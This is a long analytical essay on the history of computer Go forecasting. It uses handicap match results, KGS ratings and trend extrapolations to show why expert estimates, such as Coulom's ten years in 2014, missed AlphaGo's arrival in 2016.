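Much of the gain probably came from the network's larger size. A smaller network that Tian and Zhu trained, with about as many parameters as DeepMind's, won 43% of its games against Pachi with 10,000 playouts when Pachi could search during its opponent's turn, and 56% when it could not. DeepMind's network had won 47%. Tian and Zhu had trained their network on a single machine with four graphics cards, so training could have used much more computing power.

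Their best network held a 3-dan rating on KGS without search. It was good at whole-board play, but sometimes lost a large group by misplaying a simple local fight. Combined with tree search, at 75,000 playouts a move on 44 graphics cards, it reached 5 dan, level with the best older programs, such as Zen and Crazy Stone. Search helped the stronger networks less than the weaker ones. In one test, their first network with 1,000 playouts a move won 85% of games against the same network without search, while their best network won 63%.

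The combined program also won one game and lost one against a 6-dan professional, with a handicap of four stones. Two games are weak evidence, but they suggest that the program was about five stones, or 1,000 Elo points, weaker than the strongest players. At the usual rate of one stone a year, a program would close that gap around 2021. Someone who expected networks to keep gaining 500 points a year, and the full gain to remain when they were combined with search, would have predicted early 2018.

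Even that forecast was too late, partly because DeepMind gave AlphaGo a second network that estimated who would win from a given position. None of these move-predicting networks had such a learned evaluation function, and Go programmers had been unable to write an evaluation function by hand.

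## Match results, server ratings and the dates they implied

Tests between programs left it unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to games against people. Games against professionals and ratings on the KGS server were more direct evidence, and from 2008 there were enough of both for a forecaster to fit a trend and extrapolate to a date.

### From nine stones to four

The website computer-go.info puts games with different opponents and handicaps on one scale by subtracting the handicap from the human's grade. It counts n stones as n − ½ because a one-stone handicap only means that Black moves first without giving White the usual compensation points, which is worth about half a stone. In August 2008 Myungwan Kim, an 8-dan professional, gave MoGo nine stones and lost. His grade converts to amateur 8⅔ dan and the handicap to 8½ stones, so the result puts MoGo at about 0.2 dan,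 on a scale where 1 kyu is 0 and 1 dan is 1.

The table applies this method to the best-known results in computer-go.info's list of games between people and programs.

| Date | Human | Program | Handicap | Result | Grade implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | Myungwan Kim, 8-dan professional | MoGo | 9 stones | program won | 0.2 dan |
| July 2010 | Catalin Taranu, 5-dan professional | MoGoTW | 7 stones | program won | 1.2 dan |
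| March 2012 | Masaki Takemiya, 9-dan professional | Zen | 4 stones | program won | 5.5 dan |
| March 2013 | Yoshio Ishida, 9-dan professional | Crazy Stone | 4 stones | program won | 5.5 dan |
| March 2014 | Norimoto Yoda, 9-dan professional | Crazy Stone | 4 stones | program won | 5.5 dan |
| 2014 | Franz-Josef Dickhut, amateur 6 dan | Crazy Stone | none | Dickhut won 3–1 | about 5 dan |
| March 2015 | Chikun Cho, 9-dan professional | DolBaram | 4 stones | program won | 5.5 dan |

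The early figures depend heavily on which game one picks. According to the British Go Association, Kim put MoGo at 2 to 3 dan, about two grades above what the handicap implies. Six weeks later he gave it seven stones and won both games. In the first, MoGo spent moves 39 to 73 trying to capture a chain in a ladder, a zigzag sequence that threatens the chain repeatedly. The ladder could not work because Kim's chain had a spare empty point next to it, which is one of the first things a beginner learns to check.

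The programs also ran on very different machines. MoGo beat Kim using a supercomputer with 3,200 processor cores. Four weeks later Crazy Stone, running on an eight-core computer, beat the 4-dan professional Kaori Aoba with an eight-stone handicap, and in December it beat her with seven stones. Those wins imply ratings of −0.2 and 0.8 dan, so Crazy Stone on eight cores appeared about as strong as MoGo on 3,200.

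Opponents still did better once they knew a program, although the randomness in MCTS made it harder to steer one into a known blunder. At the Taiwan Open in February 2009, MoGo played short matches against professionals and strong amateurs. In every match where both sides won a game, the human lost the first and won the rest. Chun-Hsun Chou, a 9-dan professional, lost the first of his four games at seven stones and won the other three. Most of the results in the table are single games. If Chou had played only once, the list would show MoGo winning at 2.5 dan, six months after the game against Kim implied 0.2 dan.

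Zen then improved faster than any program before it. In August 2011 it beat the 6-dan professional Kozo Hayashi with five stones, which implies 3.5 dan. On 17 March 2012 it beat Takemiya by 11 points with five stones and by 20 points with four. The four-stone win implies 5.5 dan, two grades higher than seven months earlier. Takemiya said he'd had no idea that computer Go "had come this far". The British Go Association says it was unclear how seriously professionals took these exhibition games.

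### The halt at four stones

In 2013 the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo began the Densei-sen, an annual event in which the winner and runner-up of its computer tournament each played a professional. *Densei matches* lists the results. In 2013 Ishida gave both programs four stones, lost to Crazy Stone by 2½ points and beat Zen. In 2014 Yoda gave the same handicaps and had the same results, including the 2½-point loss. In 2015 Cho lost to DolBaram giving four stones but beat Crazy Stone giving three.

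The drop from a 20-point win in 2012 to 2½ points in 2013 and 2014 isn't evidence that programs got weaker. MCTS programs choose the move with the best chance of winning, regardless of the margin, so a program that is ahead will give up points for safety. At a fixed handicap, only the number of wins could show progress.

By that measure Zen did worse after 2012. That year it won five of its six games against professionals at four stones. From 2013 to 2015 it won one of seven, leaving out an event in Hyderabad where the list doesn't show which program played which game. The one win came at a conference in September 2015, where the organisers had again fixed Zen's handicap at four, according to the blog *Martin's Computer Go Adventures*. Zen probably didn't become weaker. Professionals had more reason to take it seriously after 2012, and some, including Chou, had by then been playing programs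 for years. The 2012 results may therefore have overstated Zen's strength, which would make the halt partly a correction.

Results in even games against strong amateurs also changed little. Dickhut, who had won the German championship eleven times, beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in 2014 and Zen 3–1 in October 2015, losing the first game of each match by 1½ points. A player who wins one game in four is about 190 Elo points, or roughly one grade, weaker than the opponent, so both matches suggest a program of about 5 dan. Zen's results in its other even matches in 2015 were inconsistent. It beat Wen-Chih Chen, a 6 dan, 2–1 in Istanbul and lost 2–0 to Rita Pocsai, a 5 dan, in Budapest.

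Zen's win with three stones against Takuto Ooomote in June 2013 doesn't fit the halt. The British Go Association calls Ooomote a top professional, but computer-go.info lists him only as 9 dan on Tygem, an internet Go server. If he was as strong as a 9-dan professional, Zen had reached 6.5 dan. Zen's loss two years later, with the same handicap, to the 2-dan professional Miori Shimosaka would put it below about 4 dan.

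The last match before DeepMind's announcement looked even worse for the programs. On 14 November 2015 DolBaram played Lian Xiao, a 7-dan professional, in three games, with the handicap moving up or down a stone after each result. DolBaram lost at four stones, lost again at five, and won at six. AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui five weeks earlier, but the result was still secret. Zen was the first program on the list to beat a professional with three stones, defeating Koichi Kobayashi by 4½ points on 23 March 2016, a little over a week after AlphaGo finished playing Lee Sedol.

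### Zen's grades on KGS

KGS ratings had a large advantage over exhibition matches because they were based on many more games. But Zen had several accounts on the server, and people who wrote about "Zen's grade" did not always mean the same account.

| Year | Grade in *Computers are very good at the game of Go* | Highest grade reported elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 1 dan | – |
| 2010 | 3 dan | 3 dan (August) |
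| 2011 | 4 dan | 5 dan (middle of the year) |
| 2012 | 5 dan | 6 dan (March) |
| 2016 | – | 7 dan, briefly (January) |

The first column comes from the blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go*, written in February 2012. The figures for 2010 to 2012 in the second column come from threads on the forum Life in 19x19. In *Zen19 had made 3d on kgs!*, the member yoyoma (2010) announced that Zen was the first program to hold 3 dan for at least 20 games. It had also been the first to hold 1 and 2 dan.

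Another member had been watching The Many Faces of Go and could not believe its 1 dan grade, because it kept making moves that he thought a 15 kyu player would have rejected. He suspected that it won only because its opponents had ten seconds a move. In reply, yoyoma pointed to a second account where the same version of Zen played slower games, with 30 minutes a side plus extra time. That account was on the border between 1 kyu and 1 dan, two or three grades below the fast one. A member called topazg found the lower grade much more believable, since he played far worse himself at ten seconds a move. Zen's higher grade in fast games was partly due to people playing worse at that speed.

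The slow account was therefore the better measure of Zen's strength in a serious game, and it was improving faster. *Computers reach 5d on KGS* (yoyoma, 2011) reported that Crazy Stone had reached 5 dan for a few days before Zen reached the grade and kept it. By 14 March 2012, three days before the Takemiya games, Zen's fast account was at 6 dan and its slow one at 5 dan. In 19 months the fast account had gained three grades and the slow one at least four. The British Go Association describes KGS grades as slightly weaker than European ones, close to American ones and rather stronger than Japanese ones. A KGS 6 dan was thus a little below a European 6 dan, which is roughly the level the Dickhut matches implied for the best programs.

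In *Computers reach 6d on KGS*, the thread that announced the 6-dan grade, yoyoma (2012) asked how long a program would take to reach a consistent 7 dan. Of 27 voters, 22 expected it within two years, and two more within three. Nobody chose three to five years. A new version of Zen first reached the 7-dan range in January 2016, almost four years after the poll, and stayed there only briefly. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, it reportedly got there by adding neural networks. The voters had followed the programs closely and were predicting only one more grade, but they assumed that the pace of the previous two years would continue, and it stopped almost immediately after the poll.

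### What Grace and Bostrom predicted

Two authors who studied artificial intelligence more broadly used the same rate of progress. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) collected data on how quickly programs had improved at games (chess and Go), factoring large numbers and four other kinds of task. She found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, and that faster hardware could account for around half of that improvement.

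Her evidence varied in quality. For the early years she used estimates by David Fotland and by Sensei's Library, a Go wiki, and Fotland warned that figures from before programs played on KGS were poor. Results from the Ing prize showed programs improving by slightly less than a stone a year, but unevenly. The winning handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change over another three years. Zen's KGS rating had risen by close to one dan a year since 2009. She also cited computer-go.info's list of matches but did not calculate a rate of improvement from it. She called those results somewhat hard to interpret because many of the handicaps were large.

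Grace's section on Go gives a rate of improvement of one grade a year but no date for beating the champions, though a reader could have calculated one. At that rate, a program at 5.5 dan in March 2013 would reach 9 dan in September 2016, six months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Starting from Zen's fast KGS grade of 6 dan in March 2012 gives a date of March 2015. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* later reprinted her graph and correctly commented that Go programs were "not yet superhuman, but getting close", but it also gave no date.

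In a table of game-playing programs in *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) wrote that the Go program Zen had reached 6 dan in fast games as of 2012 and that Go programs had recently been improving by about 1 dan a year. If that continued, he thought they might beat the human world champion "in about a decade". That means about 2022 if counted from 2012, or about 2024 if counted from the book's publication.

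Bostrom's estimate of a decade doesn't follow from his rate of 1 dan a year on computer-go.info's scale, where a 9-dan professional is only three grades above an amateur 6 dan. At that rate, a program would have covered the distance by 2015. He doesn't show his calculation, but he could have reached ten years by counting every professional grade as a full step: one from 6 to 7 dan, one from there to professional 1 dan, and eight more to professional 9 dan. Those last eight steps, however, span less than three stones. He may instead have expected the champion to be well above 9 dan, or have rounded up out of caution. His starting point and rate were both reasonable, but the estimate was six to eight years late because of the distance he assumed.

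### Working out a date

The calculation itself takes one line. If a program had grade g₁ at time t₁ and grade g₂ at time t₂, and progress continues in a straight line, it reaches 9 dan at

t₂ + (9 − g₂) · (t₂ − t₁) / (g₂ − g₁).

MoGo's win over Kim on 7 August 2008 implies a strength of 0.17 dan, and Crazy Stone's win over Ishida on 20 March 2013 implies 5.5 dan. The difference is 5.33 grades in 4.6 years, or 1.2 grades a year. At that rate, the remaining 3.5 grades to 9 dan would take another three years, until the end of March 2016. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol about two weeks before that.

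A forecast accurate to two weeks should make anyone suspicious. The table repeats the calculation with other pairs of results.

| First result | Last result | Grades gained per year | 9 dan reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoGoTW v. Taranu, July 2010 | Zen v. Takemiya, March 2012 | 2.6 | July 2013 |
| MoGo v. Kim, August 2008 | Zen v. Takemiya, March 2012 | 1.5 | July 2014 |
| MoGo v. Kim, August 2008 | Crazy Stone v. Ishida, March 2013 | 1.2 | March 2016 |
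| MoGo v. Kim, August 2008 | Crazy Stone v. Yoda, March 2014 | 0.9 | November 2017 |
| MoGo v. Kim, August 2008 | DolBaram v. Cho, March 2015 | 0.8 | July 2019 |
| Zen v. Takemiya, March 2012 | Crazy Stone v. Yoda, March 2014 | 0 | never |

In the spring of 2013, the Ishida game was a natural choice for the last point because it was the latest result, and a forecaster who used it would have been almost exactly right. The same method gave 2014 a year earlier and 2017 a year later, since each further year at four stones pushed the date back by about 20 months. A forecaster who repeated the calculation every March would therefore have become steadily less accurate after 2013, even as the actual date approached. The results from 2012 to 2014 alone showed no progress, so a forecaster who used only those could not have calculated a date.

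Changing a single grade has a similar effect. If MoGo was 2.5 dan in August 2008, as Kim thought, the gain to March 2013 is only three grades and the line reaches 9 dan in August 2018. If Ooomote counts as a 9-dan professional, and Zen's win over him replaces Crazy Stone's win over Ishida, the date is spring 2015. In computer-go.info's own graph, a win makes it only "slightly improbable" that the program was more than a stone weaker than the result implies, and a loss makes it slightly improbable that the program was more than a stone stronger. Allowing one grade of error either way at both ends of the line from Kim to Ishida gives a range from October 2014 to the middle of 2019, which is a fairer statement of what the two games could support. The range is wide, but if progress continued at a steady rate, it excludes both Bostrom's decade and Hut's century.

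The calculation also assumes that a stone represents the same difference in strength at every level, an assumption computer-go.info states for its own graph. Strong players make fewer mistakes, so one stone may change the result more often between two experts than between two beginners. If a program gains a steady 150 Elo points a year, and a grade equals 100 points around 1 dan and 250 around 7 dan, the program climbs 1.5 grades a year at first but only 0.6 later. This could partly explain the halt after 2012, and it would have made a line fitted to the earlier years too steep for the later ones.

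The implied date also depends on the level chosen as the target. Many professionals hold the grade of 9 dan, and the best of them are stronger than the rest. If the champion was one stone stronger than an ordinary 9 dan, the line from the Kim game to the Ishida game would reach his level in February 2017 instead of March 2016. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dated superhuman play to 2017, after the match with Ke Jie. By that standard, the date from the Ishida game is more than a year early, and the date from the Yoda game, which looked too late, is only six months off. A line can therefore be made to fit by choosing both the window and the target after the event.

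The other programs had fallen below the line by 2016. Zen's three-stone win over Kobayashi that March implies 6.5 dan, one grade more than its win over Takemiya four years earlier. At that rate, a quarter of a grade a year, Zen would have needed another ten years to reach 9 dan. The line from the Kim match to the Ishida match gave the right month only because AlphaGo, using a method that none of the programs in the data had used, made up in one jump the strength they had failed to gain since 2012.

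## Why forecasts still said ten years in 2014

In March 2014, Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone beat the 9-dan professional Norimoto Yoda with a four-stone handicap. Alan Levinovitz, reporting for Wired, asked Coulom when a machine would win without a handicap. Coulom thought maybe ten years, but added that he did not like making predictions. Levinovitz's article came out on 12 May (American Go E-Journal, *Wired Magazine on “The Mystery of Go, the Ancient Game That ...”*, 2014). AlphaGo beat Fan Hui seventeen months later, and Lee Sedol five months after that.

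Coulom had brought Monte Carlo tree search to Go and had written one of the two or three strongest programs in the world, so ignorance of the field does not explain his mistake. The win over Yoda put Crazy Stone at 5.5 dan on computer-go.info's scale, 3.5 grades below a 9-dan professional. Programs had improved by roughly one grade a year since 2006, and at that rate they would have closed the gap by late 2017. His ten-year forecast implied that progress would slow to about a third of a grade a year, which is surprisingly slow.

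In the autumn of 2007, when Feng-hsiung Hsu forecast a champion-level program within ten years, the best programs were around 2 kyu on KGS. They were about ten grades short, so they had to gain about a grade a year for his forecast to come true. By 2014 programs had closed nearly two-thirds of that gap, but the best-known estimate of the time remaining was still ten years.

### Who said ten years, and who did not

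In 2007, Hsu gave ten years as an upper limit, which pointed to 2017. In 2014, Coulom gave ten years as a rough guess, which pointed to about 2024, as did the philosopher Nick Bostrom's forecast that year. These are the most quoted forecasts, and they fit the usual account that estimates fell from a century to a decade and then stayed there. But they came from different people, each speaking once, and neither Hsu nor Coulom is on record as having said ten years in both 2007 and 2014.

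Other people who worked on Go programs expected a shorter wait. In August 2008, after MoGo beat Myungwan Kim with a nine-stone handicap, David Doshay told the American Go E-Journal (2008) that programs had "improved nine stones in just a year" and that he suspected "the next nine will fall quickly now". The result had shocked Doshay, who worked on the program SlugGo and had suggested the match. His first figure is hard to believe, since MoGo was rated 2 to 3 kyu on KGS the previous autumn and the win over Kim implies about 1 kyu. The next nine stones would have brought MoGo almost exactly level with a 9-dan professional. Zen had gained about five of them by March 2012, but the older programs hardly improved after that.

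Bob Hearn, who watched the same game, gave no date, but he wrote that "the days of human superiority may be numbered" if computers kept getting faster at their usual rate. His report appears in Boylston Chess Club's *Computer beats pro at US Go Congress* (2008).

Olivier Teytaud, who led the MoGo team, was more guarded. He told Shotwell (2010), in *2010 Super Computer Go*, that MoGo had beaten a top professional with seven stones and a young professional with six, but that nobody had reproduced either result. He thought seven stones was still too hard for programs against top professionals. That was in May 2010, and less than two years later Zen beat Masaki Takemiya with four stones. Teytaud may have been right about programs at the time, but anyone who based a forecast on his remark would have expected a long wait just as programs were about to improve quickly.

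The shortest forecast with a date came from Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya. In 2011 he extrapolated the trend in programs' strength and projected superhuman play in four years. Miles Brundage, who reviewed the history of computer Go for the Future of Life Institute just before the Lee Sedol match, judged the forecast to be off by one year.

Jonathan Schaeffer of the University of Alberta is the only one of these people known to have changed his estimate. In July 2014 he and two other developers of the program Fuego wrote *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014), an article on Monte Carlo methods. According to a note at the end of the online version in IEEE Spectrum, he now found it plausible that a computer would soon beat the best players. "Ten years ago, I thought that wouldn't happen in my lifetime," he said. By "soon" he probably did not mean within two years,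 however. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, he still believed that Lee would win after seeing AlphaGo's result against Fan Hui.

At the 2015 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Brundage asked Michael Bowling how long superhuman Go would take. Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, answered five years at most. Brundage published this only after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, so he may have remembered the conversation because Bowling's forecast had turned out well.

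| Date | Speaker | Forecast | Year implied | Compared with March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | Feng-hsiung Hsu | within ten years | by 2017 | correct |
| August 2008 | David Doshay | next nine stones "quickly" | none | – |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita | four years | 2015 | one year too early |
| May 2014 | Rémi Coulom | maybe ten years | 2024 | eight years too late |
| July 2014 | Jonathan Schaeffer | plausible "soon" | none | – |
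| 2015 | Michael Bowling | five years at most | by 2020 | correct |

Professional players are missing from the table because the ones who had faced programs talked about handicaps and playing style. After losing to MoGo in 2008, Kim said he had no chance when giving it nine stones and that even eight would be difficult (computer-go.info reproduces the interview). He noticed that once MoGo was ahead, it answered every aggressive move safely, even if that meant losing stones. Six weeks later he gave it seven stones and won twice, so he had at first overestimated the program.

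Wei's *Notch one more for computers* quotes a report that Yoshio Ishida called Crazy Stone "genius" after losing to it in 2013. The American Go E-Journal reprinted Yoda's remark that he was grateful to the program for easing up at the end and letting the game look closer than it was. Chun-Hsun Chou lost an even 9 × 9 game to Fuego in August 2009, the first such defeat of a world-class player, according to Schaeffer and his colleagues. None of these remarks includes an estimate of when a program would win an even game on the full board.

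### Slower progress and known faults

Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto gave one reason for caution. Go programs had improved dramatically after researchers first applied Monte Carlo methods around 2005, they wrote, but "over the past few years, progress has been slower". In their list of nine games, full-board Go was the only one in which programs had not reached professional level. They believed that programs would "eventually" play as well as the best humans, but did not say when.

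Coulom had seen the slowdown himself in Crazy Stone's identical wins over Ishida and Yoda. If he gave equal weight to the long-run rate of about one grade a year and to the lack of measurable progress against professionals in the two years since the Takemiya games, he would have expected programs to improve by about half a grade a year, which meant a wait of seven years. Ten years was a reasonable estimate if he gave more weight to the recent results or thought that the best humans were a stone stronger than an ordinary 9 dan.

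The slowdown does not explain the earlier estimates. Hsu made his forecast while Monte Carlo programs were improving fast, and based it on the speed of future chips. The computer scientists who raised their hands for ten years or more in June 2012 did so only three months after Zen's best result, before any slowdown was noticeable.

Programmers also knew by 2013 that their programs misjudged certain positions, such as those with two separate fights, and that extra playouts helped only a little. This was a good reason to doubt that faster computers would be enough. But nobody quoted in 2014 gave this as the reason for a ten-year wait, so the connection is an inference. Müller, who had helped document the faults, was one of the three who wrote a year later that programs would succeed.

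The remedy he and his colleagues proposed may better explain why programmers expected slow progress. They wanted to add "a dash of knowledge" to the random playouts. A program might, for example, tend to save stones that the opponent was about to capture, or look up the 3 × 3 area around the last move in a table of patterns. Each addition was small, and programmers had to check that it did not make the program weaker somewhere else. Someone who expected years more of this work had little reason to expect a sudden jump. He and his colleagues had also given up on the evaluation function, writing that the best solution was "to skip the evaluation process entirely". AlphaGo's designers instead trained a network to evaluate positions.

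### How far away four stones seemed

On the day Levinovitz's article appeared, a member of the forum Life in 19x19 linked to it in the thread *Man vs Machine article in wired* (yoyoma, 2014). The discussion soon turned to how to explain a four-stone handicap to people who don't play Go. The members' answers show what strong amateurs thought about the gap that programs still had to close.

HermanHiddema, a Dutch 4 dan, compared each stone to a 15-minute head start in a marathon. The best programs then needed four stones, or an hour's start. He added that cutting a marathon time from six hours to five is much easier than cutting it from four to three. Another member thought amateurs underestimated four stones because they were used to lower levels of play, where a player could gain that much with some hard study. He compared an amateur who takes four stones from a professional to a good go-kart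 driver facing a Formula 1 driver. A third estimated that a player four stones stronger would surround about three times as much territory as the opponent. A fourth pointed out that very few people ever get within four or five stones of a top professional.

If this was right, the last 3.5 grades could easily take longer than the previous five. But the comparisons describe the difficulty for people, who age and have limited years to study. There is no obvious reason for a program's progress to slow near the limit of human talent. Brundage found evidence against such a barrier in DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware. The weakest version had an Elo rating of about 2200 and the strongest well over 3000, so additional hardware alone took the same program from amateur to professional level. He suggested that humans occupy "a fairly small band" of the possible range of skill.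 DeepMind published those tests in January 2016, so Coulom could not have used them. In 2014 he could see that Zen and Crazy Stone had both stopped at a four-stone handicap, which looked very much like a barrier.

Levinovitz's article contained another hint that top-level play was different. Michael Harré, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sydney, had found that players' moves became more predictable as they improved, but that the trend reversed near professional level. He guessed that professionals were taking more of the board into account. Forum members looked up the study and were disappointed to find that it covered only 7 × 7 areas in the corners, where players follow standard sequences. One concluded that amateur dan players followed these sequences better than weaker players did, while professionals were better at departing from them. The finding was a weak reason to expect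 a long wait, since a program can choose strong moves without predicting what a particular professional would do.

Experts were also correcting people who overestimated the programs. A member called hyperpape had noticed that readers of a New Yorker article were confused about the handicap, with some taking four stones for a massive advantage and others for a small one. In his blog post, Wei quoted a passage from a report of Crazy Stone's win over Ishida. The passage did not mention the four stones, and Wei announced that computers had overtaken humans "in yet another field", which was plainly wrong in 2014. A programmer who had spent years explaining to journalists how much four stones meant would have been reluctant to predict that the gap would disappear within two years.

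### An answer for someone who does not like predicting

The only explanation from Coulom himself in the same conversation is his remark that he disliked predictions. Ten years is a convenient figure for someone who dislikes predictions because it is close enough to sound hopeful, too far off for anyone to check soon, and requires no calculation. The other programmers avoided committing themselves by giving less definite answers. Teytaud answered in handicap stones, Schaeffer said "soon", and the Fuego developers said "eventually".

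The figure is still informative. Coulom could have said two years or fifty, and he presumably thought both less likely. But someone who says "maybe ten years" while declining to predict could also believe there is a fair chance of success within five, and nobody asked him for a probability. Later accounts tended to drop the caveat and present his reluctant guess as an expert's forecast. SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, a Czech article for the tenth anniversary of the match, keeps his "maybe" but omits his reluctance, then adds that the real wait was about a year and a half. That was the wait until the match with Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional. It took 22 months for a program to beat a player of at least Yoda's standard.

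### A large team and Google's computers

Most Go programs before AlphaGo were the work of one or two people, often with other jobs. Brundage counted 15 to 20 people on DeepMind's team, against one or two at Facebook, and thought the effort was closer to that behind Deep Blue than to anything earlier in computer Go. He argued that comparing AlphaGo with Crazy Stone confused what a small team could do with modest hardware with what more than a dozen leading researchers could do with a huge amount of it. If forecasters like Coulom had small teams and modest hardware in mind, the result in Seoul did not prove them wrong.

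None of the published forecasts includes such a condition, and Brundage offered this explanation after the match with Fan Hui. But Alex Champandard, who works on artificial intelligence for games, recalled a gathering of experts in that field about a year before, where they generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go. Google had already bought DeepMind by then, in 2014, the year of Coulom's forecast.

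The table gives the number of processors in several versions of AlphaGo, though the effect of this hardware is harder to work out. GPUs are graphics processors, which run neural networks much faster than ordinary CPUs.

| Program | CPUs | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | slightly fewer than 48 | 0 |
| Facebook's program, largest version | 8 | 64 |
| AlphaGo, smallest version tested | 48 | 1 |
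| AlphaGo, standard single machine | 48 | 8 |
| AlphaGo against Fan Hui, October 2015 | 1,202 | 176 |
| AlphaGo, largest version tested | 1,920 | 280 |

According to Wikipedia, the version of AlphaGo with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs won 77% of its games against the single-machine version, a lead of about 210 Elo points, or roughly one stone. It had more than 20 times as many processors of each kind, about four and a half doublings, so each doubling added less than 50 points. The single-machine version had already won 499 of 500 games against other programs, including Zen and Crazy Stone. The extra hardware therefore made AlphaGo stronger, but it was not the main reason AlphaGo was so much better than other programs.

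Brundage, however, wrote that the smallest version of AlphaGo, running on a single GPU, would be only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and possibly no better than the newest Zen. That comparison probably understates the program's strength, because DeepMind ran its hardware tests at two seconds a move, and players have much longer in a serious game. It does show that going from one GPU to eight made a large difference. But Google wasn't the only company with that much hardware, since Facebook's researchers used up to 64 GPUs.

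Go programs had already run on large machines too. MoGo ran on a supercomputer when it beat Kim in 2008. Hearn's report gives it 800 processor cores, though other accounts give 3,200. In 2010 Teytaud's team was using 800 cores of the Dutch supercomputer Huygens, a quarter of the machine. Programmers learned from these experiments that a supercomputer added surprisingly little playing strength, because Crazy Stone did about as well on eight cores. A forecaster who considered Google's computers would have had good reason to expect little improvement from running a program like MoGo on them.

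The difference was that a neural network can also use computing power before the game starts. In *Human vs Machine*, published in the week of the Lee Sedol match, Cauwet and Teytaud wrote that Google's "phenomenal computing power" was useful when AlphaGo trained by playing against itself. They added that researchers in Edinburgh had found computing power to be the only limit on how well such networks played, referring to work that Clark and Storkey published in December 2014. A programmer who was still thinking about playouts when Levinovitz came to Tokyo would have found it hard to see why a rich company should do so much better than a supercomputer centre.

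### The networks came after the interviews

Coulom's forecast appeared in May 2014 and the Fuego developers' article in July, and Bostrom's book also came out that year. The two papers that showed what deep networks could learn from Go records followed in December. In July, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto had reviewed attempts at programs that learn any game from its rules alone, and reported "no truly successful approaches to machine learning in this sphere". That task was harder than learning one game from millions of expert moves, but their assessment suggests that they did not expect machine learning to be the next step in Go.

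The timing explains why the 2014 estimates were too long, but it is a weaker explanation for why people chose ten years in particular. It also helps explain why the figure lasted. Few journalists asked experts again in 2015, so the published estimates mostly weren't updated as the evidence changed. When DeepMind announced its result in January 2016, the best-known estimate was twenty months old. During that time, according to Brundage, Facebook's program had gained two or three dan grades within a few months.

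Bowling's limit of five years, the only dated forecast from 2015 in the table, is half as long as Coulom's estimate. Brundage's account does not show what Bowling based it on, so the shorter limit cannot be safely credited to the networks. There is also no record of Coulom's opinion after December 2014. Brundage says that he and others had argued publicly, well before the announcement, that Coulom was too pessimistic. He doubted that a forecast based on the measured trend would have given ten years or more at any point, even with the slowdown included. This is nearly right. Lines drawn through the match results from 2008 onwards gave waits of less than five years. The exception was a line drawn through only the stalled years from 2012 to 2014, which gave no date.

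### The claim that AlphaGo came a decade early

DeepMind's January 2016 paper in *Nature* described beating a professional as a feat that people had thought was at least a decade away. On the day of the announcement, Victoria Krakovna, an AI researcher and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Conn (2016) that "many experts were not expecting AI to crack Go in the next decade". Francesca Rossi of IBM, also interviewed in Conn's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, said that researchers had been waiting for computers to master Go but "did not expect this to happen so soon". Cauwet and Teytaud wrote in March that such progress "wasn't expected for another ten years or so".

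All of these statements came after the result they described as unexpected, and none cites a survey. Teytaud's is the most valuable, because he had led one of the main teams and knew the other programmers. Brundage knew of no rigorous effort to collect expert opinion on the future of computer Go. He gave Coulom's remark to Wired as an example of what people had in mind, and suspected that the claim rested on "cherry-picked and unscientific expert polls".

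The claim became broader over the following years. In 2016 it mostly concerned the victory over Fan Hui. On DeepMind's page about AlphaGo, Silver and Hassabis apply it to the defeat of a world champion, "a decade before experts thought possible". Hassabis (2026) repeats it in his tenth-anniversary essay, *From games to biology and beyond*, with the qualification "many experts", again without a source. Thore Graepel, who had moved from Microsoft to the AlphaGo team, went further in an anniversary podcast. He said that Go had been an open challenge since Deep Blue's win and that "nobody was expecting it to be solved any time soon" (quoted in ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’*), although Yamashita and Bowling had both expected it fairly soon.

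The claim that AlphaGo came a decade early also contains a small arithmetic error. A forecast of "ten years" made in May 2014 points to 2024, which is eight years after the match in March 2016. To be a full decade early, AlphaGo would have to beat a forecast of 2026, such as one made by a person who still said ten years in early 2016, just before the announcement. The recollections of Krakovna and Teytaud suggest that such people existed. But of the dated forecasts from before the match, Coulom's and Bostrom's come closest to supporting the claim, and they make AlphaGo about eight years early. It was less than four years early by Bowling's limit and late by Yamashita's trend.
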